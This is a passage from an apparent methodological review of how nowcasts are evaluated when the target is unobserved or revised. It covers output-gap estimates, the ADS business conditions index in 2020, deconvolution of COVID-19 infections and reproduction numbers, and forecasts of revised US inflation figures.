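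Berger and colleagues attribute the contrast to persistence, because the gap changes slowly and growth does not. The two columns also use different kinds of benchmark. The growth nowcast is compared with a figure that BEA compiles from its own sources, while the gap nowcast is compared with what the same equations, with the same parameters, produce a few weeks later. The monthly GDP series has the same circularity to a lesser degree. The method also uses only data up to the quarter in question, so later quarters can change an old gap only through revised data or new parameters. Here the nowcast and the benchmark both used parameters from the whole sample. In Orphanides and van Norden's terms, the test compares an incomplete quasi-final estimate with a complete one. Kuttner's model also looked steady when its parameters were fixed.

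A harder test in the same paper uses parameters estimated only up to 1990 and a benchmark from outside the model. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress, publishes its own estimates of potential output. From late 1990 to 2019, the correlation with the CBO's later, revised gap was 95% for the model's gap and 92% for the CBO's own real-time gap. The correlation with the Hodrick-Prescott filter's revised gap was 68% for the model's gap and 45% for the filter's own real-time gap. The model's lead over the filter is impressive, but its lead over the CBO is small, and correlations would not reveal a constant error like the linear trend's.

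In the second quarter of 2020, estimates of the output gap depended heavily on the model. With the data for April, May and June, Berger and colleagues' nowcast was −8.3%, and it stayed at −8.3% after BEA published GDP. They also tried two larger models that add employment growth and new claims for unemployment benefits, one using claims in levels and the other in logarithms. Over 1967–2019 the gaps from these models had correlations of 97% and 95% with the main one, but for the second quarter of 2020 they were −31.2% and −14.4%. If each model had supplied its own oracle benchmark, a nowcast of −31% could have scored as well as one of −8%. When Berger and colleagues re-estimated all three models with data for that quarter, the gaps came to −8.0%, −8.2% and −9.2%. These results favour the original model, although the three models share most of their indicators.

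### Small revisions and small errors

A nowcaster who reports a gap of zero every quarter and never revises it gets a perfect score against the final estimate, but the estimates give no information about the economy. A second nowcaster's estimates improve with later data. In this example, the true gap averages zero and has a variance of 4, the second nowcaster's revisions have a variance of 1, and the error remaining in the final estimate has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the revisions.

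| Nowcast | MSE against its own final estimate | MSE against the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 | 4 |
| Later revised | 1 | 2 |

The proxy-error formula does not apply here because each nowcast has its own benchmark. A method can therefore score best simply by ignoring evidence, which keeps its revisions small. Small revisions do not prove that a real-time estimate was accurate, although large ones do prove that it was unreliable, at least if the later estimate is better.

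*Deep-π* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate trend inflation, another hidden target. With the parameters fixed, the estimate for any month depends only on indicators up to that month, so later data cannot change it unless the model is re-estimated. The paper therefore re-estimates the model every month over the post-pandemic surge in inflation. It also compares the model's inflation forecasts with those of standard models and professional forecasters. This comparison matters more because inflation, unlike trend inflation, is published.

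Barigozzi, Lissona and Luciani (2025), in *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap*, use inflation in the same way. They estimate the gap from 118 series for 2001 to 2024 and report that it forecasts inflation better than gaps from commonly used methods. Their estimates agree with those of the European Commission and the International Monetary Fund until the debt crisis of 2011–12, but afterwards show a tighter economy. A nowcast of considerable slack in the later 2010s would therefore look more accurate against the official gaps than against theirs. But comparing inflation forecasts may not show which gap is right. Quast and Wolters considered choosing among the Fed's vintages by how well they forecast inflation, and found only tiny differences in accuracy.

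For 2020 and 2021, Barigozzi and colleagues put the pandemic's effect in a separate component without assigning it to either the output gap or potential output, because economists disagree about whether lockdowns reduced the economy's capacity. Assigning it to the gap would make the slump in demand much larger, so the score of any nowcast for those years depends on how the gap is defined, which more data cannot settle.

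Artificial economies avoid the problem because the researcher knows the true gap. Canova (2025), in *FAQ*, compared the gaps in theoretical models with estimates from standard statistical methods and found the estimates distorted. In the models, potential output moves a good deal over the business cycle and is generally correlated with the gap, which the standard methods fail to allow for. The comparison is direct evidence about the methods' accuracy, but only for economies that work like the models.

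### A daily index in 2020

The Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti (ADS) index, which the Philadelphia Fed publishes, estimates another target that nobody observes: the daily state of US business conditions. Doelp and Stark (2025), in *Methodology for the Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti Business Conditions Index*, describe how it works. Six series go in: weekly claims for unemployment benefits; monthly employment, industrial production, real personal income less government transfers, and manufacturing and trade sales; and quarterly GDP. The model assumes a single hidden daily factor,

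ADS today = ρ × ADS yesterday + a random shock,

and relates each published series to the sum of the factor over the week, month or quarter that the series covers, plus the series' own previous value and noise. The Kalman smoother then recovers the factor for every day since 1960.

Even the index's units are a convention. The model fixes the factor's average at zero and its variance at one, and the staff choose its sign so that it rises with GDP. A value of zero means average growth, not zero growth, and the index can be positive while output is still far below its earlier peak. It never fell below −2 in the 1990–91 or 2001 recession.

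The staff update the index about eight times a month and recalculate its whole history each time. *Real-Time Real Economic Activity* (Diebold, 2022), written by one of the index's designers, compares the values published during the pandemic with a later version. The table shows the newest value available on selected dates in 2020.

| Date | Data published that day | Newest value |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Benefit claims rise from 0.2 to 0.3 million | −0.2 |
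| 26 March | Claims soar | −14.5 |
| 2 April | Claims roughly double | −31.0 |
| 7 May | Claims fall again | −0.6 |
| 8 May | Employment for April collapses | −36.2 |
| 4 June | Claims fall slightly | −16.8 |
| 5 June | Employment for May rises sharply | +2.6 |

On 19 March the smoother treated the jump in claims as measurement error. A second, larger jump a week later was too much to explain that way, and the index plunged.

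In the version of 26 June, the path is a smooth curve that reaches its low in early April and returns to zero in early or mid-May. Compared with that path, the value of 7 May was nearly right, but the value of 8 May was wrong by more than 30 points even though it used more data. April's employment figure covered the whole month, so it probably wasn't enough for the model to determine whether recovery had begun by the end of April. May's figure showed that recovery had begun by then.

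The benchmark also changed between versions of the index. The low point was about −32 in the 2 April version, about −12 in the history as recalculated by 7 May, and −26.6 in a later version. An evaluator in early May would have concluded that the 2 April nowcast exaggerated the slump almost threefold, while one using the later version would have put the exaggeration at about a fifth. Evaluators cannot use the 26 June path to test the late June nowcasts, because its last values are those nowcasts.

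Diebold suggests that the later path can stand for the truth, "or at least a good assessment of truth". He has some evidence from outside the model. The NBER dated the end of the recession to April 2020, close to the later path's date of May. The path also moved inversely to COVID-19 deaths shifted by 20 days to approximate infections, though a few months of smoothed data are thin evidence. In the earlier recession, the values published from December 2008 onwards mostly agreed with a version from late 2010, but missed a second dip in January 2009.

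### Diebold's four designs

Diebold ranks ways of evaluating nowcasts from the least to the most credible:

1. Estimate the model on the whole sample, using final revised data.
2. Estimate it only on data up to each date, still using revised data.
3. Estimate it up to each date, using the vintage available then.
4. Use the nowcasts that someone actually produced and recorded at the time.

The quasi-final, quasi-real and real-time estimates of Orphanides and van Norden correspond roughly to the first three designs. For Kuttner's model, they found a root mean square revision of 0.60 points under the first design and 3.97 under the third, so the choice of design can matter a great deal. Berger and colleagues' main test uses the first design. The third is a real-time test in the usual sense, and most researchers treat it as the gold standard, but Diebold calls it "pseudo real time".

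He objects that a researcher who restores the old data still has today's knowledge. Since 2008, econometricians have changed their minds about how to handle outliers, when to re-estimate and which indicators to include. Real nowcasts also suffered from software faults, late releases and mistakes that no reconstruction would repeat. Liebermann's choice of specification gave her GDP model this advantage of hindsight.

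The later history of the ADS index supports him. Until September 2023, the Philadelphia Fed's staff estimated the parameters only on data from before mid-March 2020. Since then they have also used later data, treating the pandemic's extreme values as missing when estimating the parameters but restoring them when calculating the index. The October 2025 government shutdown cut off most of the data, and the staff devised special procedures to keep updating the index from benefit claims. Someone rebuilding the index for that month from archived data alone would not reproduce what users saw. The 2023 change also complicates the benchmark, because any difference between a value published in 2020 and today's value for the same day reflects both new data and a new way of estimating the model.

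Few nowcasts have a long enough record for Diebold's fourth design. The archives of GDPNow, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Fed staff's output gap qualify. A comparable record for a new model takes years to accumulate, and an old record may cover several versions of the same model.

The fourth design also establishes only what the nowcaster knew, not which benchmark to use. An index that had stood at zero every day since December 2008 would have a genuine real-time record and no revisions, and only outside evidence, such as the NBER's recession dates, would show that it was uninformative. The NBER announced in July 2021 that the 2020 recession had ended 15 months earlier.

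## Daily COVID-19 infections: scoring against an estimate made with finalized data

Every infection happens on a particular day, so the number of new infections per day is a real quantity, unlike potential output. But nobody counts infections on the day they occur. People fall ill days after catching the virus and get tested later still, and some never get tested. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Johns Hopkins University collected the daily case reports from each US county. In November 2020 the median delay between first symptoms and a case report was eight days, so the daily count mostly reflected infections from the week before last.

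Jahja, Chin and Tibshirani (2021), in *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections*, tried to estimate infections within days. Their target is the number of people per 100,000 who develop symptoms on a given day and whose cases eventually appear in the official reports. They call these cases infections for short, although they date them by the first symptoms.

### From case reports back to infections

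Deconvolution estimates daily infections from daily case reports and the distribution of reporting delays. In an invented example, health departments report 20% of infections after one day, 50% after two days and 30% after three. Infections are steady at 100 a day until Sunday and then rise.

| Day | New infections | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 100 | 100 |
| Monday | 200 | 100 |
| Tuesday | 300 | 0.2 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 = 120 |
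| Wednesday | 300 | 0.2 × 300 + 0.5 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 190 |
| Thursday | not yet known | 0.2 × 300 + 0.5 × 300 + 0.3 × 200 = 270 |

An analyst sees only the last column. Weekend infections account for 80 of Tuesday's 120 cases. The other 40 are 20% of Monday's infections, so Monday had 200. The same calculation with Wednesday's 190 cases gives 300 infections on Tuesday.

Subtraction like this is very sensitive to mistakes. If a county loses ten of Wednesday's cases and reports 180, the estimate of Tuesday's infections falls from 300 to 250. The analyst then subtracts too little from Thursday's 270 cases and estimates 425 infections for Wednesday, when the true number was 300.

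Jahja and colleagues therefore estimate all the days together and prefer smooth curves. They look for the infection curve that minimizes

sum of squared gaps between reported cases and the cases the curve implies + λ × roughness,

where roughness adds up the absolute fourth differences of the curve. This favors curves made of a few cubic pieces. They choose λ by leaving out every third day, filling it in from its neighbours, and checking how well the result reproduces the case reports.

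The last few days are the hardest to estimate because most of their cases have not been reported yet. In the example, the reports available on Wednesday evening cover all of Sunday's infections, 70% of Monday's, 20% of Tuesday's and none of Wednesday's. Real delays can exceed 30 days, so counts stay incomplete for longer than in the example.

The delays are also hard to estimate for recent days. Of the people who fell ill yesterday, only those with a one-day delay are already on record, so a naive calculation would put every delay at one day. Jahja and colleagues correct for this by estimating the frequency of long delays from older cases and using recent cases only for short delays.

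They estimated delays from a list of individual patients from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The list had about 30 million rows in September 2021, when the official case count was above 39 million. More than half the rows had no symptom date, and Texas was almost entirely missing. They therefore estimated one delay distribution for the whole country, which could change over time but not between places, and they consider this a weakness.

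### Nowcasts with five extra signals

Jahja and colleagues made nowcasts for every day from 1 October 2020 to 1 June 2021, for the 50 states and the 200 largest counties. On each date, they used the case counts as published that day to estimate the infection rate one to ten days earlier, a distance they call the lag.

The study's test was not strictly real-time for two inputs. It used a single September 2021 version of the patient list and removed the rows reported after each nowcast date. But the CDC updated the list only monthly, so a real nowcaster would have had older data. The study also assumed that Google's search data arrived after one day, when Google often took more than a week.

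To steady the most recent estimates, they forced the end of the curve to be a straight line and added a second penalty on day-to-day changes. The weight on each squared change is one divided by the share of that day's infections already reported. In the example, it would be 1/0.2 = 5 for the latest day with any reports and 1/0.7, or about 1.4, for the day before.

They then added five outside signals and an autoregression. The table shows the shortest lag at which each source gives an estimate and the share of places and dates for which it was available.

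| Source | Shortest lag | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution of case reports alone | 2 days | 100% |
| Autoregression on past infection estimates | 1 day | 100% |
| Facebook survey on illness in the household or community | 1 day | 86% |
| Google searches about loss of smell or taste | 1 day | 59% |
| Insurance claims: COVID-like illness, first data provider | 4 days | 57% |
| Insurance claims: confirmed COVID, first data provider | 4 days | 57% |
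| Insurance claims: COVID-like illness, other health systems | 4 days | 91% |

They had to convert signals such as the percentage of doctor's visits for COVID-like illness into infection rates. For each place separately, they regressed the deconvolution estimates of the past 45 days on the signal and applied the fitted line to the signal's latest value. Finally, they combined the converted signals. A simple average generally did better than four more elaborate methods, though one related to the Kalman filter matched it in medium and large states.

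### Errors by lag

The benchmark for scoring these nowcasts was a deconvolution of the case data available on 30 August 2021, about three months after the last nowcast. The table shows which method had the smallest mean absolute error relative to this benchmark.

| Lag | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 day | Only the autoregression and the faster signals give an estimate |
| 2 to 6 days | All the signals, and the autoregression, beat deconvolution alone; their average is best |
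| 7 days | Deconvolution alone is about as accurate |
| 8 to 10 days | Deconvolution alone is best |

Jahja and colleagues show error sizes only in charts, so these figures are approximate. Without the extra penalties, deconvolution's error at its worst lag was above 20 infections per 100,000 people a day. With both penalties, it was about 10 at worst and fell to about 4 at the longest lags. Errors were similar in the comparison with the survey and the autoregression, ranging from 4 to 10. They ranged from 6 to 13 when the claims signals were included, but that comparison covers only about half of the places and dates, and the higher errors probably reflect which ones remained.

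The extra signals thus sped up the estimates by one day and made them more accurate for about five days, but the penalties helped more, as Jahja and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the improvement from the signals may not come from outside information, because the autoregression uses none and also beat deconvolution alone up to a lag of six days. The average was rarely the most accurate method for a given place and day, but it was never the least accurate.

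### What the finalized benchmark favors

Jahja and colleagues use the August 2021 estimates as ground truth for comparison. They extended the calculation from May 2020 to late August 2021, so every day in the test had enough later reports. This removes the problem of missing cases, but the benchmark still comes from the same deconvolution, with the same kind of smoothing and delays from the same patient list.

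This circularity is similar to that of the monthly GDP series. It helps deconvolution most, especially at longer lags, where the nowcast already uses most of the reports behind the benchmark and approaches it almost by construction. Deconvolution's better score after eight days is therefore weaker evidence than the signals' better score before six. By the proxy-error formula, a benchmark that shares errors with deconvolution should make the signals look worse than they are, yet they still scored better before six days. The signals aren't fully independent either, because Jahja and colleagues calibrated them on deconvolution estimates.

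The benchmark would penalize a nowcaster for using more accurate local delays, even though Jahja and colleagues recommend that local officials substitute their own delays where they have them. Suppose that reports in one state take four days longer than the national average while infections grow by 5% a day. Deconvolution with national delays dates every infection four days too late, so its estimate for any date is too low by a factor of 1.05⁴, or about 1.22. If the benchmark is 50 per 100,000, the true rate is about 61. A health official who used the correct local delays and reported 61 would be given an error of 11, while a nowcaster who used the national delays and reported 50 would be given an error of zero.

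Delays also depend on the virus and on how a region organizes testing. In *Reconstructing COVID-19 incidences from positive RT-PCR tests by deconvolution*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) estimated delays from contact tracing of an outbreak at a bar. They advise estimating delays for a variant and testing system similar to those being studied.

Even with more data, some infection curves could not be told apart. In the example, infections that alternate between 150 and 50 a day produce 100 reports every day, because 0.2 × 150 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 150 = 100 and 0.2 × 50 + 0.5 × 150 + 0.3 × 50 = 100. A steady 100 infections a day produces the same reports. The nowcast and the benchmark both yield the steady series only because they are built to favor smooth curves. Real delays spread an outbreak at a single gathering over weeks of reports, so both will tend to flatten it.

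None of the paper's tests changes the benchmark. Jahja and colleagues chose their deconvolution method using every tenth nowcast date and excluded those dates from the final comparison. This prevents the favoritism that comes from scoring a method on the dates used to choose it, but not the favoritism that comes from the benchmark. They also scored by absolute error, which volatility researchers found can misrank forecasts when the benchmark is noisy.

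For future work, they propose turning the nowcasts back into predicted case reports and scoring those against the published counts, which would replace the estimated benchmark with a published one. In the example, a nowcaster who on Wednesday estimated 200, 300 and 300 infections for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday would predict 270 cases for Thursday. But the alternating series would score as well as the steady one, and a wrong delay distribution could go unnoticed, because the error from converting cases to infections largely cancels when infections are converted back to cases.

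Published cases also leave out people who never took a test. Chitwood, Russi and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020*, concluded that reported cases were about a quarter of true US infections by the end of 2020. Jahja and colleagues avoid the problem by defining their target as infections that get reported. As a result, expanding testing raises the target even if the epidemic hasn't changed.

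Antibody surveys, which test for signs of past infection, are an imperfect benchmark for all infections. Their samples may be unrepresentative, and antibodies can fade until some tests miss them. Chitwood and colleagues' estimates disagreed with the CDC's surveys and were more closely correlated with hospitalizations and deaths across states.

### Simulated epidemics with a known truth

Researchers who simulate an epidemic know the true values, so they don't have to choose a stand-in. Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski (2026), in *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers*, did this for the effective reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. It equals today's infections divided by a weighted average of recent infections, with weights that depend on how long people take to pass the virus on. If today has 120 infections and the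 weighted average is 100, the number is 1.2. If officials detect only a quarter of infections, the ratio is 30/25, which is still 1.2, so a constant undercount doesn't change the result.

Their method, ConvRt, deconvolves reports into infections, then estimates the reproduction number from those infections. It uses the penalties on recent days from Jahja and colleagues. To test it, they took estimates of the reproduction number for the 2022/23 US influenza season, made with a method outside the comparison, and treated them as the truth. They then simulated daily hospital admissions from that curve, assuming that 1.5% of infections led to admission. A second simulation used a smoother curve and noisier admissions.

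At each of 18 weekly vintages from October to January, every method estimated the reproduction number for the last seven days. The table gives mean absolute errors in hundredths, so 4.14 means the estimates were off by about 0.04 on average. "Hindsight" is the error when the method had the whole series. The interval error is the difference, in percentage points, between how often intervals contained the truth and how often they should have, averaged over six levels from 50% to 95%.

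| Method | Uneven curve: nowcast | Hindsight | Interval error | Smooth curve: nowcast | Hindsight | Interval error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvRt | 4.14 | 0.84 | 9.1 | 2.51 | 0.62 | 2.7 |
| EpiNow2 | 4.29 | 0.83 | 17.2 | 2.14 | 0.82 | 5.3 |
| estimateR | 7.17 | 1.74 | 56.7 | 4.24 | 1.18 | 51.3 |
| EpiEstim | 7.16 | 7.40 | 52.1 | 3.67 | 3.45 | 35.9 |
| EpiLPS | 6.45 | 4.64 | 57.9 | 2.98 | 2.01 | 46.8 |
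| rtestim | 6.70 | 4.46 | 25.4 | 5.09 | 2.18 | 25.8 |

ConvRt and EpiNow2, the model behind the CDC's published influenza estimates, were about equally accurate, and each did slightly better in one simulation. Goldwasser and colleagues simulated each season only once, because EpiNow2 was slow and often failed to converge, so differences this small could be due to chance. ConvRt's intervals were better calibrated, with about half of EpiNow2's interval error in both simulations.

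The hindsight columns measure the proxy error of a benchmark made from finalized data, which cannot be measured with real data. On the uneven curve, ConvRt's error was about a fifth as large with all the data as in real time. If the model is right, its later estimates approximate the truth well. But in another simulation, where the reproduction number jumped, ConvRt's hindsight error reached 3.79 because its smooth curve rounded off the jumps. A benchmark of this kind could therefore be poor around a sudden lockdown.

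Later data did not improve EpiEstim's estimates. EpiEstim treats reports as if they were infections, so its estimates lag behind the epidemic. Later reports don't correct this lag, because the estimate for a date uses a seven-day window that ends on that date. Like the nowcaster who always reports an output gap of zero, EpiEstim would therefore look almost perfect if scored against its own finalized estimates, although the simulation shows that it is one of the least accurate methods.

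### Checking the intervals

The usual formula for confidence intervals does not account for the bias that the penalties introduce in recent days. In one simulation, ConvRt's 95% intervals from that formula contained the true value only 51% of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues instead based their intervals on past revisions. They treated estimates at least 14 days old as settled, collected the gaps between earlier nowcasts and the settled values, and used those gaps to set the interval width.

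This uses an oracle benchmark to measure uncertainty, and the simulation allowed a check against the truth. The revision-based intervals had an interval error of 4 points in that check, compared with 42 for the formula. (The 4 matches neither figure in the table above, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

The true values were unavailable for real influenza admissions, so each method's weekly nowcasts were compared with its own end-of-season estimates. In the 2023/24 season, ConvRt's 95% intervals contained its final curve 96% of the time, and EpiNow2's contained its own final curve 76% of the time. For 31 December 2023, ConvRt's nowcast was 1.0 and EpiNow2's was 1.1, while the final estimates were about 0.9.

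These results favor ConvRt, but they are weaker evidence than the simulated results because each method had a different benchmark and ConvRt's intervals are designed to cover its own revisions. The test also used finalized admissions, which hospitals had almost certainly revised since the nowcast dates. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that accuracy may be worse with the incomplete counts available at the time. Jahja and colleagues' test was stricter in this respect because it used archived case counts.

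### What simulated truth leaves open

A simulation can show that a method fails even under favorable conditions, as it did for EpiEstim, and how fast errors shrink as data arrive. But ConvRt and EpiNow2 were given the delay distribution used to simulate admissions and the correct timing of transmission, information that nobody has in a real epidemic.

Even in a simulation, evaluators have to choose which series to treat as the truth. *Conditional Inverse Learning of Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers Inference* (2026) scores its reconstructed infections against the expected number of infections each day, the noisy counts drawn from that expectation, and the expectation recalculated from those counts. If the expected number is 100 and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a perfect estimate of the expectation still misses the counts by about 8 on average, while a method that reproduced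 the noise exactly would have zero error against them.

Goldwasser and colleagues also estimated the reproduction number for COVID-19 in Los Angeles under six assumptions about the average time between one infection and the next, ranging from 3.5 to 6 days. The estimated peak in the winter of 2020 ranged from about 1.3 to about 1.5. That 0.2 spread is about five times ConvRt's average nowcast error in the harder influenza simulation, and it remains after all the case reports are in.

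## US inflation and other monthly indicators: first against later releases in recent tests

Unlike infections, US inflation has an official figure for almost every month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the consumer price index (CPI), and BEA publishes the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the Federal Reserve uses for its 2% target. Both have a "core" version that excludes food and energy. The CPI changes after publication mainly because the Bureau recalculates its seasonal factors every February, while BEA also revises the data behind the PCE index. Five studies from 2026 tested forecasts of inflation and other indicators and chose different benchmarks.

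### From a nowcast of the first figure to a forecast of a later one

The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland publishes nowcasts of monthly inflation that aim at the first official figure. Kuang (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*, turned them into forecasts of a later figure. If m is the nowcast, A the first release and B the later one, then

B = m + E + D,

where E = A − m is the initial error and D = B − A is the revision. If the nowcast is 2.0, the first release 2.3 and the later release 2.2, the initial error is +0.3 and the revision −0.1.

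The split is useful because the data on the two parts cover different periods. A forecaster learns the initial error within weeks but may wait more than a year for the revision. Past revisions also go back further than past nowcasts. For PCE, revisions start in July 2000 and nowcast errors in September 2013. A typical PCE forecast in the study could draw on 53 initial errors and 258 revisions, but on only 49 months with both.

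The target is the change in inflation, meaning annualized inflation over the latest three months minus annualized inflation over the previous three. If prices rise by 0.5% in one three-month period and 1% in the next, annualized inflation goes from about 2.0% to 4.1%, and the target is about 2 points.

Kuang takes all three price levels in this calculation from the same vintage, because otherwise a revision would count as inflation. If the Bureau first put January's index at 100.0 and later raised the whole series by 0.2%, dividing April's new level by January's old one would overstate three-month inflation by about 0.2 points, or about 0.8 points at an annual rate.

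To forecast the later figure, Kuang first regresses past revisions on past first releases, with a separate intercept for each calendar month. Adding each past initial error to the current nowcast then gives one possible first release. The regression predicts a revision for each of these, and the forecast is the average of the resulting distributions. For core PCE in June 2025, for example, the calculation used 62 past errors and a regression on 270 past releases.

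The benchmark is the first annual update in the following calendar year, which for the CPI is February's seasonal update. By then, a figure's age ranges from about a month for December to about a year for January. The test covers reference months from 2022 to 2025 and has 134 outcomes, 46 for each of the two CPI series and 21 for each of the two PCE series. PCE has fewer because 27 of the 48 months lacked a usable vintage from the forecast date.

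Kuang judges 90% prediction intervals by their interval score, which is

width + 20 × the distance by which the outcome falls outside.

Lower scores are better. An interval from −1 to +1 scores 2, its width, if it contains the outcome. If the outcome is 1.3, which is 0.3 outside the interval, the score is 2 + 20 × 0.3 = 8. The table shows the average score over all 134 outcomes.

| Method | Uses the Cleveland Fed nowcast | Mean score | Mean width | Outcomes inside |
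|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision predicted from the first release | Yes | 3.37 | 2.32 | 118 |
| Revision predicted from the initial error | Yes | 3.43 | 2.29 | 116 |
| Initial errors and revisions treated as unrelated | Yes | 3.47 | 2.71 | 125 |
| Joint model of successive releases | No | 4.64 | 4.01 | 124 |
| Autoregression on real-time vintages | No | 4.85 | 3.66 | 117 |

The new method in its linear form (first row) scores 27% better than the joint model, which follows work by Clements and Galvão and allows volatility to change over time. A version with a curved regression scores 28% better. But the two simpler methods that start from the Cleveland Fed nowcast also beat the joint model, by 25 and 26%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from starting with a good nowcast, and only two or three points from the new treatment of revisions.

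The longer revision history matters more for PCE than for CPI. When Kuang restricted the regression to months with a recorded nowcast, the mean score for core PCE worsened from 2.67 to 5.03, while core CPI's barely changed. The restricted version did better on more PCE dates than the full version, so the long history helped by preventing a few large misses. With 21 outcomes and a penalty of 20 per point, misses totalling about 2.5 points would account for the whole gap for core PCE.

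The 134 outcomes are also far from independent. Neighbouring months share price levels, core and headline inflation cover most of the same prices, and one annual update revises many months at once. Kuang measures variation by grouping the outcomes by year, which leaves four groups.

Initial errors and revisions may also be correlated. If each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 2 when they are uncorrelated but 3.6 when their correlation is 0.8. The Cleveland Fed nowcast for June 2025 implied that core PCE inflation had slowed by 1.56 points. The probability of a slowdown was about 98% if errors and revisions were treated as unrelated, and about 91% under the least favourable relationship between them. The later release showed that inflation had risen by 0.12 points.

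Kuang proposes declaring a slowdown only if the probability is high enough under every possible relationship. At a 95% threshold, this rule would have withheld the mistaken call for June 2025. But for core CPI it also withheld six of eleven calls, all of which later proved correct.

### A fixed target with real-time and revised inputs

In *Forecasting in the Fog*, Agyekum and Obese (2026) tested for hindsight in the input data rather than in the benchmark. They forecast 12-month CPI inflation three, six and twelve months ahead, once with archived data and once with today's revised data, and scored both sets of forecasts against the latest revised figure. They re-estimated eight models every month from February 2007, which gave just over 200 forecasts at each horizon.

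The table shows the RMSE of five of the models. The Phillips curve predicts inflation from current inflation and the gap between unemployment and its five-year average. Random forests and gradient boosting combine many small decision trees.

| Model | 3 months, archived | 3 months, revised | 12 months, archived | 12 months, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
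| Phillips curve | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Linear regression, nine predictors | 0.97 | 0.90 | 2.17 | 1.78 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.91 | 1.80 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.30 | 1.45 |

Accuracy barely moved for the models that use only inflation and unemployment, and gradient boosting did better at twelve months with the archived data. None of the 24 tests comparing a model's two sets of errors found a credible difference. (One produced a statistic of about 394,000, which Agyekum and Obese attribute to a numerical fault.)

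The linear regression is the exception. Its twelve-month RMSE is 22% higher with archived data, which moves it from clearly ahead of the Phillips curve to clearly behind. The difference was not statistically significant, but twelve-month forecasts overlap so much that about 200 of them provide few independent observations.

Scoring against the first CPI release would have changed little. Revisions to 12-month CPI inflation had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so if they were unrelated to the forecasts, they would have raised an RMSE of 0.81 by less than 0.01.

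Switching from archived to revised data changed how much the random forest relied on each predictor much more than it changed the model's accuracy. Agyekum and Obese measured each predictor's importance for every three-month forecast, using the model as it stood when the forecast was made. They used SHAP values, which divide a forecast among the predictors according to how much each one changes it, averaged over every order of adding them. With archived data, current CPI inflation had an average importance of 0.83 and PCE inflation 0.04. With revised data, the importance of CPI inflation fell to 0.22 and that of PCE inflation rose to 0.78. They conclude that the model's reliance on PCE inflation is largely a product of hindsight.

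### Revisions that look too large

That conclusion depends on PCE inflation being heavily revised. The table shows the revisions Agyekum and Obese report, calculated as the final 12-month growth rate minus the first, in percentage points.

| Series | Mean | Standard deviation | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Payroll employment | −0.03 | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| Real GDP | −1.76 | 4.51 | 15.13 |
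| PCE price index | 1.44 | 3.18 | 11.15 |

The last two rows cannot be ordinary revisions. Twelve-month US PCE inflation has stayed between roughly −1.5% and 7% since 2000. An 11-point revision would mean BEA had first reported either a fall of more than 4% or a rise of more than 9%, and it published neither. Agyekum and Obese open their paper with a quarter in which successive estimates of GDP growth were −1.4%, −1.5% and −1.6%.

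A likely explanation is that some growth rates mix two price base years. BEA sets its price index to 100 in a base year and measures real GDP in that year's prices. Every few years, usually in a benchmark revision, it moves to a later base year, which lowers every value of the price index and raises every value of real GDP. Suppose prices rise by 3% over a year and the new base lowers the index by 10%. Last June's level then changes from 120 to 108, and this June's level is 111.2 on the new base.

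- Both levels from the new vintage: 111.2 / 108 − 1 = +3.0%
- Last June's level as first published: 111.2 / 120 − 1 = −7.3%

Comparing the second line with the correct rate gives a false upward revision of 10.3 points. The same mistake makes first-release GDP growth too high, so its false revision is downward.

The signs and sizes of the reported means both fit this explanation. With a benchmark revision about every five years, about one 12-month growth rate in five would span a change of base. If the other revisions averaged zero, the affected rates would have to be off by about 5 × 1.44 = 7.2 points for PCE and 5 × −1.76 = −8.8 points for GDP. After five years of inflation at 1.5 to 2%, moving the base year would lower a price index by 7 to 9% and raise real GDP by 8 to 10%. The CPI, which has kept the same base period since the 1980s, and payroll employment, which counts people, don't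 have this problem, and their revisions are small.

This is strong circumstantial evidence, but only checking the archived index levels could confirm it. Agyekum and Obese attribute the 15-point GDP revision to a benchmark update in 2023. They write that they use year-over-year growth to avoid base-year problems, but this works only if both levels come from the same vintage.

If the mistake also affected the predictors, it would explain much of the rest. The archived PCE series would show a false drop of about 7 points for a year after each change of base, so a random forest would learn to ignore it and use the CPI. The linear regression would lose accuracy, as it did, because it cannot ignore a predictor only in its bad years. The shift in importance would then reflect a data error that no real forecaster faced.

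The paper's formula dates all the archived predictors to a single day, so the mistake may be confined to the table of revisions. If so, the shift from the CPI to PCE needs another explanation. The two inflation rates may be so similar that a random forest's choice between them is partly arbitrary. Either way, the result is weak evidence that forecasters relying on revised data misjudge which predictors matter.

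### A forecasting model that uses revision history

Forecasters could also give a model the revisions themselves. Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, proposes adding each figure's age and past revisions to the inputs of Chronos-2, a general forecasting model trained on many kinds of series. Ahmed also requires every growth rate to come from a single vintage. The full model has not yet been run on real data, and the published results come from simpler models on artificial data.

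The main test generated two monthly series with a drifting hidden level. Each month's first release contains an error related to the previous month's, and the error shrinks in new versions published 30, 90 and 180 days later. Revisions therefore mostly remove noise. For 24 months of each series, the models forecast the next month's first release and the version published 180 days later, giving 48 forecasts of each target. The table shows mean absolute errors.

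| Model | First release | Value after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.979 | 0.748 |
| Linear model with revision history | 1.037 | 0.717 |
| State-space model | 1.033 | 0.795 |
| Autoregression given later revisions | 1.173 | 0.671 |

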